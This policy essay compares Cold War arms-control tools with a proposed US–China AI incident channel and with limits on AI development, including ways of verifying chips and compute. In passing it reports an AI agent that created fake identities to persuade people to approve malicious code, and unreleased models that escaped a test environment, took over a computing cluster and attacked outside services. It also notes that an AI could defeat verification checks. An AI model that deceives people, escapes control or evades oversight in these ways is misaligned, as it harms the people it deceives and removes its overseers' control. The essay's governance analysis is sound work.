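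The notice would be more believable if it arrived before China had found the intruder. Suppose Chinese officials think any given break-in of this kind has a 20 percent chance of being deliberate. After an accident, Washington has a 50 percent chance of finding out and sending an early notice. After a successful spying operation, it has little reason to draw attention to the intrusion, so the chance of an early notice is only 5 percent. Out of 1,000 such break-ins, 800 would be accidents, and 400 of those would lead to an early notice. Of the 200 deliberate break-ins, 10 would lead to one. Since 10 of the 410 early notices would follow a deliberate break-in, an early notice should lower the officials' estimate from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

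If China has already found the intruder and complained, a guilty government and an innocent one would both blame a faulty agent. Chinese officials would learn nothing from that explanation, and their estimate would stay at 20 percent. A guilty government could therefore use a late notice as an alibi. Including times and file names would help, because China could check them against its own records, but a spy agency behind the intrusion would know them too.

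### What carries over from the hotline and the naval rules

Most of the mechanisms in the Cold War agreements would work for AI incidents, but several conditions that made them effective are missing.

| Feature | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Equal equipment and shared costs | Yes |
| Written messages in each side's own language | Yes, once both sides agree on technical terms |
| Frequent test messages | Yes, at almost no cost |
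| A direct link between leaders | Partly. It suits a crisis, but most notices need technical staff |
| Rules against specific acts | Partly. Governments could name acts such as entering the other's public systems, but nobody can guarantee that an agent will obey |
| Violations that the other side can see | Only in part. The victim may see the damage but not the cause |
| Signals between ships | Yes for drones and uncrewed boats, no for software agents |
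| Private yearly reviews | Yes, although companies and the press may publish first |
| Professionals who know the work and command those who do it | No |
| Prompt retaliation in kind | Poorly, since the victim may retaliate against the wrong party |

The test messages may be the easiest feature to copy. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact. Operators who exchanged a message every day would discover a broken link or an absent colleague before an emergency. But they could not make their governments answer a difficult question. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the EP-3 collision in 2001.

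Private developers complicate almost every other part of the channel. A Soviet admiral who admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules could also promise to punish the pilot, but an American diplomat cannot give orders to an AI company's engineers, and the company may not know how to stop its agents from repeating a mistake. The Chinese trawlers that harassed the *Impeccable* raised a similar difficulty, since their civilian crews let Beijing deny responsibility. A government that denies involvement in an AI company's incident may be telling the truth, but the other side has no easy way to check.

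The two countries' companies also differ in how much they disclose. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their regulator more than they tell the public. But if Washington hears about more incidents than Beijing does and passes them on, it will give away more information than it receives. American officials might then think the channel helps China more than the United States, even though both sides have the same equipment and the same rights.

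Attribution is even harder when the model is open source. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are, and that users can modify them without the developer's knowledge. Someone in a third country might alter a Chinese model, run it on rented American computers and lose control of it. Neither Beijing nor Washington would clearly be responsible for sending a notice, and each might reasonably suspect the other. Elmgren and Koh want to keep arguments about attribution out of the channel and to use other means to handle clearly hostile acts by governments. That would keep the messages short, but the recipient often won't know whether an act was hostile until someone explains it.

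An agent's behaviour can itself be misleading. According to the report on ChinaTechNews.com, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. A victim who found those messages would probably suspect a human criminal or a foreign spy. Even if the developer knows what its agent did, it may not know why.

Naval officers also had a common profession: they had learned the same Rules of the Road, and some had commanded the kind of ship they were discussing. People who investigate AI incidents have no equivalent rules and do not yet agree on basic terms. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an American government workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal report to an authority. Elmgren and Koh adopt this distinction but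 prefer "notification" to "reporting", because "reporting" suggests a legal duty. They also list existing schemes, including the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents, that the two sides could use for a standard form. There is a small international community of researchers, and Ruhl quotes a joint warning about catastrophic risks that leading AI scientists issued in Beijing in 2024. But these scientists do not command the agents the way admirals commanded ships.

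### What a notice gives away

A notice can reveal what an agent is capable of and which of the company's safeguards failed. China might learn that an American model can break into a type of system that Chinese models cannot, and how it did so. China's reply can also reveal how well it detects intruders, for example if officials say they have known about this one for a week. Arms control inspections created a similar problem.

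One solution is to limit notices to what happened inside the other country's systems. China could in principle find most of that information itself, so the notice would mainly save it time, and the agent's design would stay secret. But China would also want to know about the flaw that let the agent in so it could fix the flaw, and American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep using it.

Secrecy also gives governments a reason to stay silent about the most worrying cases, those involving agents skilful enough to avoid detection. Suppose that sending a notice does Washington 20 points of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while getting caught after saying nothing does 100. If China has a 30 percent chance of discovering the break-in, the expected harm from silence is 30 points, and Washington does better to send the notice. If the agent is skilful enough to reduce that chance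 to 10 percent, the expected harm falls to 10 points, and Washington does better to stay silent.

The two sides could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance on events that always require a notice, so that neither has to decide case by case. The launch-notification agreement of 1988 did this for long-range missiles. A similar rule for AI might require a notice whenever a government learns that an agent from one of its companies has entered the other country's public systems without permission, however small the damage. But in 1988 each side had satellites and radars that could detect an unannounced launch. Nobody has a comparable way to detect a break-in that leaves no trace, so the rule would work best for agents that someone was likely to catch anyway.

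## Limits on AI development compared with limits on missiles

An incident channel would leave the United States and China free to build any AI system they liked. An AI counterpart to SALT or the INF Treaty would cap or ban some part of AI development. The two governments have announced no talks on such an agreement, but researchers have worked out in some detail what it could limit and how each side could check the other's compliance.

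### What an agreement could limit

SALT limited launchers because satellites could count them. In AI, specialised chips are the easiest thing to count. Companies train their leading models on thousands of these chips, in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it.

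| Limit on | What each side would have to count or measure | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI chips made, sold and installed, and their locations | SALT's launcher totals |
| Training compute | Calculations that go into a single model | SALT's limits on the size of silos |
| AI-run AI research | Computing power spent on experiments, or the delay before a new model helps to build the next | The proposed ban on MIRV flight tests |
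| Dangerous capabilities | Scores on agreed tests, for example of breaking into computers | None |
| Military uses | Weapons that can act without a person's approval | Bans on types of weapon |

AI-run research has drawn the most attention in 2026 because leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect their models to be able to do all of it by 2028. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how companies divide their computing power. A company could keep serving its customers, but the rules would limit how much computing power it used for research. They would apply to American companies first and become international as early as possible.

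Military uses of AI look hardest to limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons. An inspector would have to examine the software of a drone in service, and its owner could install different software the next day.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Among the systems Baker reviewed in 2023, inspections of civilian nuclear industry are a closer parallel to limits on AI than SALT is, because they cover goods that also have peaceful uses. Nearly all countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and monitor it with cameras. Early inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections.

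Baker concluded that checking AI development could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons had been, if engineers developed ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data and governments started a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and several colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of checks, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation.

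### How the checks would work

Chip accounting would resemble a nuclear inventory:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity that is hard to forge, and reports its sale.
2. The buyer declares which data centre holds it.
3. Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list, and leave cameras behind to show whether anyone moves them.
4. Owners report every later sale, breakdown and disposal.

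A small sample of the declared chips can be enough. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the list, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. But sampling the list cannot detect chips that were never on it, such as those sold before the register began or those from an undeclared factory.

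Someone therefore has to look for secret data centres. Satellites can spot large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and power lines, and suppliers' records can show who bought the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says rogue data centres are difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and chip records could still expose such a violation, but checks on AI chips would fail if thousands of ordinary consumer devices could do the training.

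Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a group that favours such checks, gives the example that a government might want to prove that certain chips only run finished models and do not train new ones. A meter on the power supply can help, because the thousands of chips in a large training run work in step and their power use tends to rise and fall together, while requests from users produce a less regular pattern. An operator could disguise training by adding pointless calculations. Training has also become harder to tell apart from running a finished model, because much modern training consists of a model producing answers and learning from them.

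Spot checks would give stronger evidence. The data centre's operator would record its work and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. The inspectors would then choose a few moments at random, and a sealed computer that both sides trusted would repeat the calculations from those moments and report only whether the results matched. Because the inspectors would already have the fingerprint, the operator could not rewrite the record undetected after learning which moments they had chosen.

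The sealed computer also deals with Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors who may learn too much. In August 2026 the Washington think tank IFP described a more ambitious version, in which a trusted AI system would read a company's secret files, report only whether the agreement had been broken, and then have its memory wiped. INF inspectors used a cruder device of this kind, a detector that, according to Fujimoto and Benz, distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off. But a chip can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one in seconds, whereas an SS-25 could not become an SS-20 once the inspectors had left.

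| Method | What exists | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Sales records, cameras and inspection routines from the nuclear field | A shared register and identities that owners cannot forge |
| Data-centre detection | Satellites, supplier records and spies | A reliable way to find small, scattered sites |
| Power metering | Meters | Analysis that works when the operator is trying to deceive it |
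| Checks built into chips | Commercial security features, such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing | Versions that resist an owner who can take the chip apart |
| Spot checks | Research designs | Systems that work across a whole data centre |
| AI inspectors | Models that can read code and documents | A model that both governments trust, and proof that it has forgotten what it read |

IFP judged that none of these technologies was mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. It recommended building a data centre designed for verification from the start, and holding a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. The contest would be a useful test because the methods have to work against an owner who is trying to defeat them. That owner may have help from AI, and *Mechanisms to Verify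 International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

Governments could make up for weak verification technology with stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would keep inspectors in data centres continuously. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The draft notes that American slaughterhouses already have to stop work when no government inspector is present. Like the INF ban, this rule is easy to check, because there is no legitimate reason for a chip that should be off to draw power, but it would also stop much harmless work.

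### Missiles and AI side by side

Missile silos stay in place and are visible to satellites, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy or its developer can publish for anyone to download. The INF Treaty's inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching a crew burn its rocket motor, but nobody can prove that a deleted model has no surviving copy. A limit on AI therefore has to take effect before a model exists, which is why most proposals concern chips and training.

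Counting chips has the same weakness as counting launchers. SALT let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and better algorithms let developers get more capability from each chip. Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, studies this problem for limits on training compute. Suppose a dangerous model needs 400 units of computing today, an agreement allows 100, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. In two years a company could build the model without breaking the agreement. The weakness is slightly worse for AI, because a better algorithm, unlike a multiple-warhead missile, needs no flight test that the other side could detect.

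A limit on capabilities would become outdated in the opposite way, by binding much sooner than the negotiators intended. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model can handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. In November the best public models reached about 27 hours. If the trend continues, a ceiling of 100 hours would start to bind about seven months later.

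SALT I took 30 months to negotiate. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow from 27 hours by a factor of about 320 in that time. IFP used an older estimate of about seven months per doubling, which still gives a factor of about 20. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the trend may not last, but at either rate the models under negotiation would be obsolete before the two sides signed. An agreement would need a body like the Standing Consultative Commission, but with much more power than the superpowers gave the original, so that it could revise the limits several times a year.

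Missiles also had no commercial use. The same chips that train a dangerous model can run a hospital's records or a translation service, so a cap on chips would cost the economy far more than a cap on launchers. A narrower rule against particular kinds of research would cost less, but it depends on checking what the chips are being used for, which is the least developed part of verification. IFP concludes that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

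The last difference is that private companies own most advanced AI, whereas the superpowers owned the missiles they limited. This matters less than it first appears because governments can bind companies by law, and IFP thinks the United States could enforce limits at home without new technology. Private ownership did not prevent inspection during the Cold War either, since Soviet inspectors spent years outside an American company's rocket plant in Utah. Companies would object to inspectors near their trade secrets, as Soviet generals objected to inspectors near their own secrets.

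### Positions in late 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

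In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model could help to build its successors. In that essay, Amodei still opposes a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it talks to China.

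A waiting period partly avoids the problem of limits becoming outdated, because it limits speed rather than setting a fixed ceiling, but the delay may be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a model with very wide ranges.

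The American administration refused to slow AI development. Two days after Amodei and other AI executives called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to competition with China and describes Congress as divided. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate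 AI* (Terry, 2026).

China's statements on AI safety are hard to reconcile. Xi has called for coordination on safety and for human control of AI, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts him with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the American campaign for pacing a "Cold War tactic". The Russian state outlet Sputnik International reports in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) that Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times said both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not were trying to contain China. These comments show how Beijing might view an American offer, though the experts do not speak for the government.

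### Would relative gains rule out a limit?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, estimated that the US was six to nine months ahead of China and warned that it could lose that lead through too much regulation (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Faster progress makes such a lead more valuable. If China follows the same path and METR's doubling time is right, a country six to nine months ahead has models that can handle tasks three to six times as long as its rival's models can. At the older doubling time, the tasks would be only about twice as long.

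The case against limits is stronger for AI than it was for missiles under SALT. Once each superpower could destroy the other, another hundred missiles changed little. AI has no obvious point at which greater capability stops being useful, and a lead might grow if better models build better successors. A state might therefore never catch up with a rival that cheated for a year. In Grieco's terms, k, the weight a state gives to the gap between its rival's gains and its own, should be high.

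The United States and China would also struggle to agree on terms. If both stopped where they are, China would stay behind. Moscow rejected the freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 because it would have left the Soviet Union behind in the same way. If only the United States slowed down, it would give up its lead. Amodei would combine coordination with export controls, asking China to help manage a race while the United States restricts China's supply of chips. Beijing has good reason to see that as a bid for advantage.

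Supporters of limits reply that the winner might not be safe either. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet. If such agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory, they would threaten American computers, and vice versa, so each country would gain from the other's caution, as each superpower gained when the other protected its missiles. Lifland adds that making advanced AI safe is likely to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States could not gain enough time by itself.

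A simple calculation shows when the two arguments lead to different conclusions. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, losing it at −50, staying level at 0, and a disaster that strikes both sides at −1,000. A leading country with a 70 percent chance of winning expects 55 from the race if there is no disaster. It should prefer an agreement that removes the danger if racing carries more than about a 5 percent chance of disaster. If the chance is 1 percent, it should race. These numbers are invented, but they show that two officials who care equally about relative gains can disagree about a limit because they estimate the danger differently.

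Jervis thought the fear of nuclear war too weak to support a security regime, because either superpower could prevent a war by giving way. By contrast, neither the United States nor China can prevent an AI disaster by slowing down alone, since the other might still cause one. Each therefore has a reason to want a joint limit, provided that both believe in the danger. Trump has dismissed the danger, and the Chinese experts treated American warnings as a manoeuvre.

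There may also be an AI version of mutual vulnerability. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate through AI. If both sides expected this, a lead would be worth less and k would fall. But submarines can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage has to happen before the other side succeeds. A government would have to find the project in time, and might attack a harmless data centre because it was afraid to wait.

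The relative-gains argument is therefore strong against a binding cap in 2026, when neither side could verify the other's compliance without drastic inspections. It is much weaker against developing verification methods together. IFP recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would not commit either country to slowing down. This preparation still carries a risk, because engineers who show a rival how to verify a data centre may also reveal how the data centre works.
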